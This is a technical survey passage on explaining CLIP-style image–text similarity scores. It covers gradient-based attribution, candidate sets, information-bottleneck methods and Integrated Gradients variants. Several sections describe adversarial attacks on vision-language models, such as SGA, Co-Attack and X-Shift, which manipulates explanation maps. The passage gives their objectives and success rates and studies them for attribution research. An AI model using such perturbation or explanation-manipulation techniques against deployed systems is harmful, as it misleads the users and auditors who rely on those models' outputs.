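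Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give the size of the gradient as the sine of the angle divided by $\|u\|$, or

$$\|\nabla_u s\| = \frac{\sqrt{1 - s^2}}{\|u\|}$$

For example, let $u = (10, 0)$ and $\hat v = (0.3, 0.954)$, so that their cosine is $s = 0.30$. The gradient of $s$ with respect to $u$ is $(0, 0.0954)$. Moving $u$ to $(10, 1)$ raises the cosine to 0.393, close to the predicted 0.395. Moving it to $(11, 0)$ leaves the cosine at 0.30.

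The square root is 0.954 at a similarity of 0.30 and 0.980 at 0.20, so the cosine is far from flat in this range. It flattens only when the two vectors point in nearly the same or opposite directions. A class probability is almost flat at 0.9999, which is one cause of the saturation problem. Saturation can still occur inside the image encoder, because the gradient for the pixels is $J^\top \nabla_u s$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $u$ with respect to the pixels, and $J$ can be close to zero even when $\nabla_u s$ is not.

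### Candidate sets

A user can bring back classes by choosing a candidate set, the captions among which the system has to decide. A softmax over their scaled similarities gives each caption a probability:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\kappa s_c)}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa s_j)}$$

If an image is compared with several captions, an attack can stop when a different caption ranks first. The scale, the factor that multiplies the cosine similarities, matters a great deal. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100 during training. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *CLIP* software, the released model returns cosines multiplied by 100.

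At this scale, small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. In one of OpenAI's examples, a picture gets a probability of 99.3% for "a diagram", 0.4% for "a dog" and 0.3% for "a cat". These probabilities correspond to a cosine for "a diagram" that is only about 0.055 higher than the cosine for "a dog".

The candidate set also determines what there is to explain. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20 to three captions. The gradient of the first caption's probability is

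$$\nabla p_1 = \kappa\, p_1 \big[\,p_2\,(\nabla s_1 - \nabla s_2) + p_3\,(\nabla s_1 - \nabla s_3)\,\big]$$

At a scale of 100, removing the second caption has these effects:

| | All three captions | Second caption removed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the first caption | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Its probability | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Weight on the contrast with the second caption | 10.5 | none |
| Weight on the contrast with the third caption | 0.0035 | 0.0045 |
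| Lead that an attack has to overcome | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Removing the second caption reduces the total weight in the gradient by a factor of about 2,300, even though the image, its caption and the network are unchanged. Rescaling the heatmap's colours to the usual range would hide this drop but would not restore the old map. With all three captions, 99.97% of the weight is on what separates the first caption from the second. Once the second is removed, the map can only show what separates the first from the third.

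An attack-path method would return a non-empty map in the second case, because it keeps collecting gradients until the top caption changes. But the attack would have to overcome a lead five times as large, and it would move towards a different caption.

The scale has a similar effect. If it were 14, as at the start of CLIP's training, the first caption's probability would be only 0.50, and the contrast with the third caption would have 24% of the weight instead of 0.03%. Explaining the softmax output therefore requires using the model's actual scale.

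OpenAI's documentation includes an example with 100 candidates, one for each class in CIFAR-100. For one picture, the top answers are "snake" at 65.3% and "turtle" at 12.3%, while "crocodile" gets 1.75%. If "snake" and "crocodile" were the only candidates, the same similarities would give "snake" 97.4%.

Zhu and colleagues object to explanations that need extra examples. They argue that if CLIP already matches a picture strongly with the word "cat", explaining the match shouldn't require 100 more pictures of cats and 100 without cats. This objection is fair when the question is why one image and one text get a high similarity. But in retrieval, the other candidates are part of the decision. A user who asks why one caption ranked above another has already named the contrast, so the answer should show the map for that contrast.

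A large candidate set is less arbitrary than a small one, but the result still depends on which texts are in it. Zheng and colleagues use every text in a dataset as a candidate when they attack an image. In their gradient, as in the example above, the captions closest to the image have by far the most weight, so it matters whether the dataset happens to include a close rival.

### Words do not change gradually

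A text encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. The similarity has a gradient with respect to these vectors, so an attack can change them in small steps. But almost no point in this vector space corresponds to a token. The base-sized SigLIP has about 32,000 tokens for English, and a text encoder of that size typically gives each one a vector of 768 numbers.

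As an invented example, suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, with "dog" at (1, 0), "puppy" at (0.8, 0.4) and "cat" at (0, 1). An attack takes a signed-gradient step of 0.1 from "dog" and reaches (0.9, 0.1), which matches no word. The nearest word is still "dog", so rounding to a real word cancels the step. If the attack takes a second step before rounding, it reaches (0.8, 0.2), where the nearest word is "puppy". Rounding then changes the whole word at once, and the gradient at "dog" may poorly predict the effect of that change. If the picture shows a young dog, "puppy" could raise the similarity that the attack was trying to lower.

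Integrated Gradients has the same problem. Moeller and colleagues start from padding tokens, which fill the unused places in a short text, and move in a straight line to the caption. If the line runs through the token vectors, the points in between don't correspond to any text, whereas an image halfway between black and a photograph is still a dim photograph. In most of their experiments, they instead draw the line through a late layer of the encoder. Each token's vector there already contains information from the rest of the sentence, as they acknowledge, so the credit for a token is no longer strictly credit for that word.

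Swapping whole words avoids impossible texts. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a different but plausible one, and the similarity fell in 95.2% of the pairs they made from COCO. But a swap is a large change, so a gradient doesn't reliably predict its effect, and there is no path along which to add up credit. Text also has no equivalent of a perturbation too small to see. Zheng and colleagues note that limited noise doesn't change how a person understands an image, whereas an attack on a text may distort its meaning or introduce spelling errors.

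Deleting words from a caption is the closest equivalent of hiding part of an image, and it has similar drawbacks. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* that captions become ambiguous when too many tokens are missing. Deleting "no" from "a street with no cars", for example, makes the caption describe a different picture rather than just removing information.

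### Several captions can be right

In image–text retrieval, it is often unclear which answers are wrong, and therefore whether an attack has succeeded. COCO pairs each image with five captions and each caption with one image, and the usual tests count any other match as an error.

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, measured how many correct matches COCO's labels leave out. They took 1,261 images and 1,332 captions from COCO's test set, collected the top five results for each from five models, and asked paid workers whether the pairs matched. After adding matches from an earlier dataset, they had an average of 17.9 correct captions per image and 8.5 correct images per caption. COCO's own labels covered only 21.1% of the captions that the workers had accepted for an image, and 13.8% of the images they had accepted for a caption. These counts include partial matches, which the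 workers accepted with reservations. However, the workers probably missed some matches, because they mostly judged pairs that at least one model had ranked highly.

An attack that pushes the labelled caption out of first place may therefore not have caused a mistake. Chun and colleagues, for example, show a photograph that fits both "A man taking a swing at a tennis ball" and "A person hitting a tennis ball with a tennis racket". If these are the captions at 0.30 and 0.28 in the example above, nearly all of the map reflects the difference between two correct descriptions of the same scene. This difference shows something about how CLIP processes sentences, but little about why the picture fits a caption about tennis.

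In the extreme case, the second caption is an exact copy of the first. Each then has a probability of one half, $\nabla s_1 - \nabla s_2$ is zero, and no change to the image can separate them. A user could instead add the probabilities of all the correct captions and treat them as one class. This removes the false contrast, but someone has to decide which captions are correct. The combined probability in the example is also 0.99996, which leaves almost no gradient at the starting image.

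The training data have the same defect. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption that all the other texts in a batch are unrelated to the image "usually noisy and imperfect". CLIP has therefore been trained in some cases to distinguish between captions that fit a picture equally well, possibly by details that no person would consider important.

### Scores that depend on pairs

In a dual encoder, the score is a sum of products, each multiplying a number from the image by a number from the text. In the simplest case, $s = xy$, where $x$ measures how clearly the picture shows a dog and $y$ measures how clearly the caption mentions one. Here both are 1, and a value of 0 would mean the dog is absent from that input.

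A map of the image holds the caption fixed and gives $x$ a credit of 1. A map of the text holds the image fixed and gives $y$ a credit of 1, so the two credits add up to twice the score. Running Integrated Gradients over both inputs at once gives each a credit of 1/2, and these add up to the score. But we can't tell from any of these credits that the dog in the image would have contributed nothing if the caption had been about a boat.

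With two objects, the maps can fail to distinguish a sensible model from an absurd one. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for a dog and a ball in the picture, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the words "dog" and "ball":

$$s_A = x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_2, \qquad s_B = x_1 y_2 + x_2 y_1$$

Model A matches the dog with "dog" and the ball with "ball", while model B swaps the two words. When all four values are 1, both scores are 2, and the separate maps for both models give every feature a credit of 1. Telling the models apart requires a quantity that belongs to a pair of features, such as the second derivative $\partial^2 s/\partial x_1 \partial y_2$, which is 0 in model A and 1 in model B. Moeller and colleagues build explanations from pairs for this reason, as do Baniecki and colleagues. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies Baniecki and colleagues'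 approach to a medical version of CLIP.

Explaining pairs of features takes a lot of computation because there are so many of them. In an example from Baniecki and colleagues, a CLIP model with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 226 single features but 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 join a patch to a token. The remaining pairs lie within the image or within the text, and they can matter too. For example, the words "no" and "cars" affect each other before the text encoder produces its vector.

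A user can recover some pairings by making several separate maps. With only "dog" in the caption, model A's image map highlights the dog and model B's highlights the ball. This method is less reliable in a real network because shortening a caption also changes how the encoder represents the remaining words.

### Where each obstacle comes from

Each of these obstacles also occurs in some other task, which helps to show where it comes from:

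| Task | Fixed list of answers | Inputs that can change gradually | Features to match across two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a photograph | yes | yes | no |
| Classifying a sentence as positive or negative | yes | no | no |
| Comparing two photographs with a dual encoder | no | yes | yes |
| Judging whether a photograph supports a sentence | yes | image only | yes |
| Scoring one image and one text with CLIP | no | image only | yes |

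The lack of classes, the dependence on a candidate set and the uncertainty over which answers are wrong come from similarity scoring and retrieval, so they would remain even if both inputs were photographs. They disappear in visual entailment (fourth row), where a fused model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. Zheng and colleagues attack a fused model on this task through its final classification layer, much as one would attack an image classifier.

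The lack of small steps comes from the text and affects any language model, including text-only ones. The dependence on pairs arises in any model that compares two inputs, and it is harder to isolate when the model fuses them. Moeller and colleagues can calculate their pair terms from two separate integrals only because CLIP's encoders work independently.

Zero-shot classification avoids most of these problems. If the captions stay fixed and only the image changes, the text vectors act as the weights of a classifier's last layer, so CLIP becomes an ordinary image classifier whose classes the user wrote. Existing attack-path methods should work here with little change, provided the captions describe clearly different things.

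A poor map from CLIP could result from the design of its image encoder rather than from language. Many CLIP models use a vision transformer, and MFABA scored below even Integrated Gradients on MaxViT-T, a transformer that classifies images without using text. Running the same attack on a plain classifier with the same kind of image encoder would help to separate the two causes.

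## Could attacks on image–text models supply the missing path?

Zhu and colleagues run MFABA on CLIP as a comparison method in their 2025 paper, so they must have found some loss for it, though the main text doesn't name it. This is evidence against their claim that adapting the loss functions of AGI and MFABA to multimodal tasks is "infeasible". Their own method adds up gradients of the cosine similarity along a path that scales one layer's features up from zero, and they prove that the credits sum to the change in the score.

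Security research provides stronger evidence, because gradient attacks on image–text models have existed since at least 2022. Zheng and colleagues designed one that treats captions as classes. It applies a softmax to the image's dot products with a set of text vectors, then uses gradient ascent to increase the loss for the texts that match the image. When the texts are a fixed list of class captions, this is essentially the loss that MFABA increases.

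In ten steps, and without changing any pixel value by more than 2/255, the attack cut CLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 89.2% to 0.01% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.3% to 0.004% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, CLIP usually assigned the attacked image to the class it had ranked second before the attack. MFABA searches for the same kind of change, from the original class to the nearest one.

### What the attacks try to do

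Retrieval attacks differ in what they change and what they push apart. Zheng and colleagues compared several on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each, using a CLIP model with a vision transformer. Image attacks could again change pixel values by at most 2/255, and text attacks could replace one word per caption.

| Attack | Objective | Images whose top-ranked caption is correct |
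|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.5% |
| Words only | replace a word so that the caption's vector moves | 61.8% |
| Image only | push the image's vector away from its original position | 25.6% |
| Both, separately | combine the two attacks above | 17.2% |
| Co-Attack | choose the changes to words and image together | 7.3% |
| SGA | push each input away from its whole set of matching partners | 0.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues' attack, image only | push the image away from its own captions and towards others | 0.0% |

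*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes Co-Attack as increasing the distance between the attacked pair's vectors and the original pair's. SGA (Set-level Guidance Attack) instead lowers the similarity between each attacked input and its matches in the other modality. It uses several captions and sizes for each image so that the result doesn't depend on a single caption.

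The last row matters most for attribution. Attacking the image alone is enough to ruin retrieval, so a method that explains the image side can leave the caption unchanged. But the result depends on the texts that guide the attack. When Zheng and colleagues used the names of 80 object categories instead of the dataset's captions, 16.6% of images still had a correct caption ranked first. With 1,000 category names, 11.5% did.

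Many of these attacks exploit weaknesses specific to one encoder. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computed attacks on one model and tested them on others, using 1,000 Flickr30k images and 5,000 captions. A plain PGD attack on the image succeeded 70.9% of the time on the CLIP model it was computed on, which has a vision transformer, but only 5.4% of the time on a CLIP model with a ResNet-101 encoder. The paper's own attack, which changes both the image and one word, reached 74.1% on the ResNet model, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier attack tested. Part of that success comes from the text, since replacing a word alone succeeded 30.4% of the time. A path from a plain attack would therefore mostly reflect one encoder's weaknesses, which is the problem that led AttEXplore to borrow transferable attacks.

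### What an attribution path would need

None of these attacks sums its gradients to explain a score. To turn one into an attribution method, an analyst would need a scalar to differentiate, an end point, a stopping rule and a way to handle words. The analysis below derives these requirements from the path formula and has not been tested experimentally.

For a fixed caption, similarity to the image $x$ is a function $s(x)$, and MFABA's trapezoid rule can approximate the integral for $-s$ just as it does for a classifier's loss. With small steps, the credits add up to the fall in similarity wherever the attack ends, so completeness cannot help choose the end point.

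A small example shows how much the end point matters. Suppose an image has two pixels, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the image encoder passes them through unchanged, and the caption's vector is $(1, 0)$. The similarity is $a/\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is 0.89. Signed-gradient steps lower $a$ and raise $b$ at the same speed. With very small steps, the credits are:

| Similarity at which the attack stops | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Sum | Share of $a$ |
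|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 42% |
| 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 52% |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 60% |

Each pair of credits adds up to the fall in similarity, but the more important pixel is $b$ if the attack stops early and $a$ if it stops late.

### Choosing a scalar and an end point

If the question is why one caption ranks above another, the natural scalar is the difference between their similarities:

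$$m(x) = s_1(x) - s_2(x) = \hat u(x)\cdot(\hat v_1 - \hat v_2)$$

The attack stops when $m$ reaches zero and the captions tie. The credits then add up to the first caption's original lead, which might be 0.02.

Explaining a single pair is harder. One could stop the attack when the similarity has fallen to a level typical of unrelated captions, but this level changes during the attack. Liu and colleagues measured average similarities on Flickr30k and found that attacks designed only to separate matching pairs also lowered the similarity of pairs that don't match. Suppose an attack lowers an image's similarity to its caption from 0.30 to 0.20, while its average similarity to unrelated captions falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The gap between them is still 0.15. A map of the fall from 0.30 to 0.20 would mostly show what makes the image resemble texts in general, rather than what makes it fit this caption.

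Subtracting the average similarity to a large sample of unrelated captions would remove this shared part. The attack would stop when the caption scores no higher than the average. The answer would still depend on the sample, but much less on whether it includes one close rival.

Images with several correct captions need further care. Zheng and colleagues' loss averages the log-probabilities of all the matching captions, with equal weight for each. This can make correct captions compete. Suppose two correct captions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 and a wrong one has 0.20. With CLIP's scale of 100, the correct captions have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Differentiating the loss shows that the attack first moves the image's vector in the direction

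$$(0.88 - 0.5)\,\hat v_1 + (0.12 - 0.5)\,\hat v_2 = 0.38\,(\hat v_1 - \hat v_2)$$

apart from a tiny term for the wrong caption. The first step therefore pushes the image towards one correct caption and away from the other. The printed loss has no scale factor, so the weights in Zheng and colleagues' experiments may be less extreme. Treating the correct captions as one class avoids the problem, and the tiny gradient that this leaves at the starting image doesn't hinder a signed-gradient step, which ignores the gradient's size.

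### Choosing the path

An attack that follows the image's similarity to the caption would lose almost all negative credits. Silva and colleagues propose an attack that might avoid this, because it uses no text. It pushes the image's vector away from its original position and disrupts the encoder's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each patch in a transformer draws on the others.

An analyst could take the path from such an attack and compute the credits from the caption's own similarity to the image, which would allow negative credits. Every caption would also share the same path, so the map for the difference between two captions' similarities would equal the difference between their maps. This would restore linearity, which AGI, BIG and MFABA lack.

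Such a path can reach images that the network treats very differently. The part of Silva and colleagues' attack that only moves the image vector succeeded 97.9% of the time against a ViT-B/16 classifier on ImageNetV2, compared with 99.9% for a PGD attack that used the labels. But the path doesn't depend on the caption, so it may barely change the similarity that the user wants to explain. It also needs a random start, because an image's similarity to itself is at its maximum, where the gradient is zero, and different starts may lead to different maps.

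The size of the steps matters too. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, note that SGA and its successors still use signed steps of constant size. In a test on image classifiers, they computed attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on Inception-v3. The success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty, under the same limit on the total change. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to the constant step size, which makes the attack overshoot and swing back and forth as it nears its goal. Another possible reason is that a longer search fits the attack more closely to ResNet-50's peculiarities.

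Either way, this creates a conflict for attribution. More steps make the credits add up more accurately, but may lead to an end point that has less effect on other networks. Tao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the sign of each pixel's accumulated gradient with the gradient's actual value, multiplied by a factor that never increases. They added this to the strongest image–text attack they tested, using the transformer version of CLIP to create the attacks and the ResNet version to test them. The success rate rose from 69.1% to 73.2%. They didn't test whether such a path also gives better attributions.

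### Handling the words

Text has no gradual path, so an analyst could explain the caption by adding up the effects of replacing whole words. Suppose "a dog on grass" has a similarity of 0.30 to a picture, replacing "dog" with "cat" lowers it to 0.24, and then replacing "grass" with "sand" lowers it to 0.21. Without using a gradient, this gives credits of 0.06 for "dog" and 0.03 for "grass", which add up to the total fall of 0.09. But replacing "grass" first might give credits of 0.07 for "dog" and 0.02 for "grass", so the analyst would have to choose an order or average over all of them, as the Shapley–Shubik rule does.

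The replacement words that attackers choose aren't suitable for this purpose. Attackers want the caption to keep its meaning, so Liu and colleagues use synonyms instead of a language model's suggestions, which may replace "love" with "hate". But if a true synonym lowers the similarity, the drop is due to a quirk of the text encoder. Measuring how much "dog" contributes to the match requires a replacement that changes the meaning but still leaves a plausible sentence.

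### Do the maps survive small perturbations?

Even with a sensible end point, an attack path collects gradients from altered images, and small alterations can change the explanations of image–text models. *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that perturbing only the image shifts the attribution maps of both the image and the text. These maps combine the gradient of the similarity score with how strongly CLIP's summary of an input matches each part of that input.

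Feng and colleagues illustrate the shift with an example but don't report its average size. Across 11 image datasets, a 100-step attack reduced CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy from 61.9% to 4.3%. They then trained a small set of extra inputs to CLIP, called prompts, with a penalty for any difference between the maps of clean and attacked images. With prompts trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 49.7% on clean images and 24.7% under attack, slightly above the 24.2% under attack of the best earlier method.

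In a separate test, they trained on only some of the classes. Adding the penalties on both maps raised accuracy under attack from 23.4% to 25.4% on the classes left out of training. This modest gain suggests that stable maps and stable answers are somewhat related.

Feng and colleagues interpret the shift in the text map as a disruption of the model's internal logic, though they also suspect that the effect travels through the gradients. For a dual encoder, the gradients offer a simpler explanation. The attack leaves the caption's vector unchanged, but the gradient of the similarity with respect to that vector depends on the image vector, so moving the image vector changes which words the map highlights. It is reasonable for the text map to change, since it shows which words make the caption fit an image that CLIP now represents differently. This is still a problem for an attack path, because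 the text maps at its start and end describe the caption's fit to different image representations.

Attacks can also change a map without changing the model's prediction. Babadi and Karimipour (2026) designed one such attack, X-Shift, in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*. Their map shows the cosine similarity between each image patch and a text, and X-Shift tries to make patches resemble a misleading text, such as "ground" in a picture of a bench. They tested three CLIP vision transformers on three datasets and compared the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack. Their overlap score is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, so a lower score means a larger shift.

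| Dataset | Overlap score | Approximate share of top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

The last column follows from the overlap score. About a third of the top patches changed on ImageNet, a substantial shift, but most stayed the same on Flickr30k, so Babadi and Karimipour's claim that their attack can manipulate explanations "arbitrarily" is too strong.

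Other results in the paper also weaken its conclusions. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of the objective meant to move the map, the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so the map moved more without it. They describe this result as minimal drift. The attack may disturb the map without steering it very well.

The evidence that X-Shift leaves predictions unchanged is also weaker than it looks. No class probability changed by more than 0.004 in the main tests, but ordinary attacks that changed CLIP's prediction altered the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. Babadi and Karimipour probably computed these probabilities from cosines without multiplying them by CLIP's scale of 100. With 1,000 classes, raising one cosine from 0.2 to 0.3 would then raise its probability only from about 0.0010 to 0.0011. The more direct evidence is a comparison on an airplane and a cat, in which the top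 prediction stayed the same under X-Shift.

In that comparison, X-Shift changed pixel values by at most 4/255, whereas the ordinary attacks could change them by up to 128/255. The ordinary attacks moved the maps further, but they also changed the prediction. For the smaller CLIP model, the overlaps were 0.06 to 0.38 with the ordinary attacks and 0.50 with X-Shift.

### Consequences for attack paths

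X-Shift limits its whole perturbation to 4/255, less than a third of a single AGI step (0.05, or nearly 13/255). If maps can change this much within 4/255, an attack path of ordinary length may pass through images with quite different explanations, and summing along the path would mix them.

Two differences make the risk hard to estimate. X-Shift searches for changes that alter the map, rather than the score as an attack-path method does. Patch similarities are also easier to manipulate than gradients of the score, because the image vector in CLIP's vision transformers comes from a separate summary token, so the final patch vectors can change without affecting the score. Babadi and Karimipour also show shifts in maps from RISE and a gradient-based method, but they describe those maps as diffuse even on clean images.

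An analyst could check this directly by computing the gradient map at every step of the path and comparing its top patches with those at the original image. In the two-pixel example, $b$ has two thirds of the total slope at the start, but by the time the similarity has fallen to 0.20, $a$ has five sixths of it. If a real path shows a similar reversal, the analyst should report the maps from its early and late steps separately, because their sum would hide the change.

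## Which methods were built to explain image–text models?

Most researchers explaining CLIP changed the score to be explained, limited what passes through one layer of an encoder, or looked for image patches and words that match, rather than starting from adversarial attacks. Their methods need no stopping point, although several reintroduce a baseline or require the user to choose a layer of the network.

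### COCOA: similarity to one set of examples minus another

COCOA (contrastive corpus attribution) replaces the class score with a difference between two average similarities. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, designed it for models that produce vectors and no labels. The user chooses a corpus $C$ of examples that share some property and a contrasting set $F$. For an input $x$, the score is

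$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(x, c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{r \in F} s(x, r)$$

With CLIP, $x$ can be an image and the examples can be captions. COCOA defines only the score, and the user can apply almost any attribution method to it, including Integrated Gradients. Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on supervised models and several kinds of self-supervised model, and used it to locate objects in images without training a detector.

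COCOA's score covers both differences that could determine where an attack path stops: one caption's lead over another, and its lead over the average of many unrelated captions. Lin and colleagues suggest something close to such an attack as future work. They propose combining their score with counterfactual methods, which use gradients to change an input until it meets some objective.

COCOA makes explicit the comparison that any similarity score needs, though Zhu and colleagues object to the extra examples. Because COCOA averages over these examples, each of 100 contrasting captions has 1% of the weight, whereas a softmax can give almost all of it to one close rival. A more serious limit, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge, is that COCOA cannot explain similarity to a corpus the model has learned nothing about. It would still return a map, so they want a separate test for whether the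 model's vectors contain the relevant information.

### M2IB: how much noise can each feature take?

M2IB (multi-modal information bottleneck) adds noise inside an encoder and learns which activations must stay intact for the image and text to match. It comes from Wang and colleagues at New York University, a different team from the one behind BIG. Let $z$ be the activations at one layer. Each activation gets a gate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the rest of the encoder receives

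$$Z = \lambda \odot z + \sigma\,(1 - \lambda) \odot \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A gate of 1 passes the activation unchanged, and a gate of 0 replaces it with noise of size $\sigma$.

For the image side, the objective is to maximise

$$I(Z, E_{\text{text}}) - \beta\, I(Z, X_{\text{image}})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $E_{\text{text}}$ is the caption's vector. The first term rewards gates that keep whatever the image shares with the caption, and the second penalises everything they let through. Nobody can compute either term exactly, so Wang and colleagues use approximations. For the first they assume that the caption's vector follows a bell curve centred on the image's vector. For vectors of length one, the logarithm of that curve is the cosine similarity plus a constant. The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler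 (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of $Z$ is from pure noise:

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[s(Z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Z \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big)$$

The method sets the gates for one image–caption pair in ten optimisation steps. The map shows the divergence at each patch, summed over the patch's channels. The same procedure in the text encoder gives a map of the words.

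The parameter $\beta$ sets the penalty on information. A very small $\beta$ lets nearly everything through, and a very large one almost nothing. The scale of $\beta$ is hard to interpret from the formula alone. CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder has about 38,400 activations per layer, and the cosine can change by at most 2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the best gates could therefore keep a total divergence of at most 20, but a single activation of size 1 with its gate half open already adds 0.44. The software therefore presumably averages the divergence instead of summing it.

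Wang and colleagues chose $\beta$, $\sigma$ and the layer from 27 combinations, using a retraining test like ROAR on separate image–caption pairs. In the same kind of test on 2,000 captioned web images, removing the areas M2IB ranked highest raised the retrained model's loss by 10.6%, against 7.7% for the next-best method. This is useful evidence because few attribution papers retrain a model, but M2IB had an advantage because its settings were tuned on that measure. On chest X-rays, M2IB's maps overlapped with the marked findings by 22.6%, barely more than the plain saliency map's 21.6%. M2IB also passed a sanity check, because its maps changed when Wang and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

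Wang and colleagues concede that M2IB is sensitive to its settings. Zhu and colleagues measured this on the same web images, using the image Confidence Drop, which is the average fall in similarity when only the highly attributed parts of the image remain. It rose from 0.87 to 2.97 when they raised $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.9. They also object to the random noise, which can lead the optimisation to different results on different runs, and to the lack of negative values. A divergence is never negative, so M2IB cannot mark a cat's face as evidence against the caption "dog".

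Their remaining objection is that the divergence doesn't directly measure an activation's effect on the similarity. A short calculation supports this. With $\sigma = 1$ and both gates half open, an activation of size 1 has a divergence of 0.44 and one of size 3 has 1.44, so the larger looks more than three times as important even if both affect the similarity equally. In M2IB's defence, its objective is to find what the encoder must keep to preserve the match, and a feature can be necessary for that without making a contribution that can be added to those of other features.

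### NIB: Integrated Gradients inside the network

The Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB), Zhu and colleagues' own method, replaces M2IB's thousands of gates with a single number. One scalar $\lambda$ multiplies every activation at the chosen layer:

$$\tilde z(\lambda) = \lambda z + \varepsilon$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the bottleneck is open, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise gets through. Zhu and colleagues then let the noise shrink to nothing and follow the similarity $s$ as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. The credit of patch or word $i$, summed over its channels $c$, is

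$$A_i = \sum_c \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(\tilde z)}{\partial \tilde z_{ic}}\,\frac{\partial \tilde z_{ic}}{\partial \lambda}\, d\lambda$$

The following derivation uses only these two equations. Without noise, $\tilde z = \lambda z$, so $\partial \tilde z_{ic}/\partial \lambda = z_{ic}$. This factor doesn't depend on $\lambda$ and can move outside the integral:

$$A_i = \sum_c (z_{ic} - 0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(0 + \lambda(z - 0))}{\partial z_{ic}}\, d\lambda$$

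This is the Integrated Gradients formula applied to one layer's activations, with a baseline of all zeros. NIB therefore uses a fixed reference and a straight path, both of which AGI was designed to avoid.

The identity explains NIB's good properties. Like any version of IG, it gives the same map each time, allows negative credits, and has credits that sum to the change in similarity. But the information theory adds little to the result. Zhu and colleagues bound the information that passes through the bottleneck by a quantity proportional to $\lambda^2\|z\|^2/\sigma^2$. This bound falls as $\lambda$ falls, but as the noise level $\sigma$ goes to zero, it becomes infinite for every $\lambda$ above zero. Without noise, dividing $\lambda z$ by $\lambda$ recovers $z$ exactly, so the bottleneck loses no information until $\lambda$ reaches zero.

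#### What does a zero activation mean?

A black image is at least an image, whereas a layer of zeros is a state that a transformer never reaches in normal use. CLIP's encoders also normalise each token's vector before every attention step, subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. The vectors (1, 3) and (0.5, 1.5) both become (−1, 1). Multiplying all the activations by $\lambda$ therefore leaves the input to the next attention step unchanged, and that step computes

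$$z' = \lambda z + \mathrm{Attention}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(z)\big)$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the old activations fade, but the attention output still carries information about the picture at full strength until $\lambda$ is close to zero. That information then drops sharply and disappears completely only at zero. The normalisation typically adds about 0.00001 to the squared spread to avoid dividing by zero, so for activations with a spread near 1, nearly all of the drop happens below $\lambda = 0.01$. NIB uses ten steps by default, and evenly spaced steps would either miss this drop or, if one of them fell exactly on zero, greatly exaggerate it.

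The normalisation also affects which patches get credit. Summing slope times activation over a patch's channels measures how the score responds when the patch's whole vector is scaled up or down. Because of the normalisation, this scaling doesn't change what the next attention step computes, so the patch gets no credit for its effect through that step. It gets credit only through later steps, which use its vector after the attention output has been added. If a user applied NIB just before the last layer, every image patch would get zero credit, apart from the jump near $\lambda = 0$. Zhu and colleagues use layer 9 of 12, which leaves several later steps, so their maps aren't empty.

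These consequences follow from the equations and the architecture, and could easily be tested by plotting the similarity against $\lambda$. One of Zhu and colleagues' results suggests that the integral may not have converged. When the number of steps increased from 5 to 20, the text Confidence Drop rose from 0.21 to 0.47 on the web images and from 0.38 to 0.83 on Flickr8k, another set of captioned photographs, while the image scores hardly changed. Extra steps should make a sum over a smooth path more accurate and change it less and less.

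The choice of layer also matters, although Zhu and colleagues present NIB as a way to avoid depending on such settings. On ImageNet, layer 3 gave a better image Confidence Drop than layer 9 (0.69 against 0.90) but a much worse text one (2.37 against 0.42). A more natural baseline might be the activations that a blank image or an empty caption produces at the same layer. The later layers would then start from activations that a real input can produce, and the straight line from there to the actual activations would no longer consist of rescaled copies of one vector.

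### Grad-ECLIP: attention values weighted by gradients

Grad-ECLIP makes image and word maps from an encoder's attention layers with a single gradient computation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, start from the fact that CLIP's vision transformer reads its final image vector from one summary token. In the last layer, this token's attention output is a weighted average over the patches:

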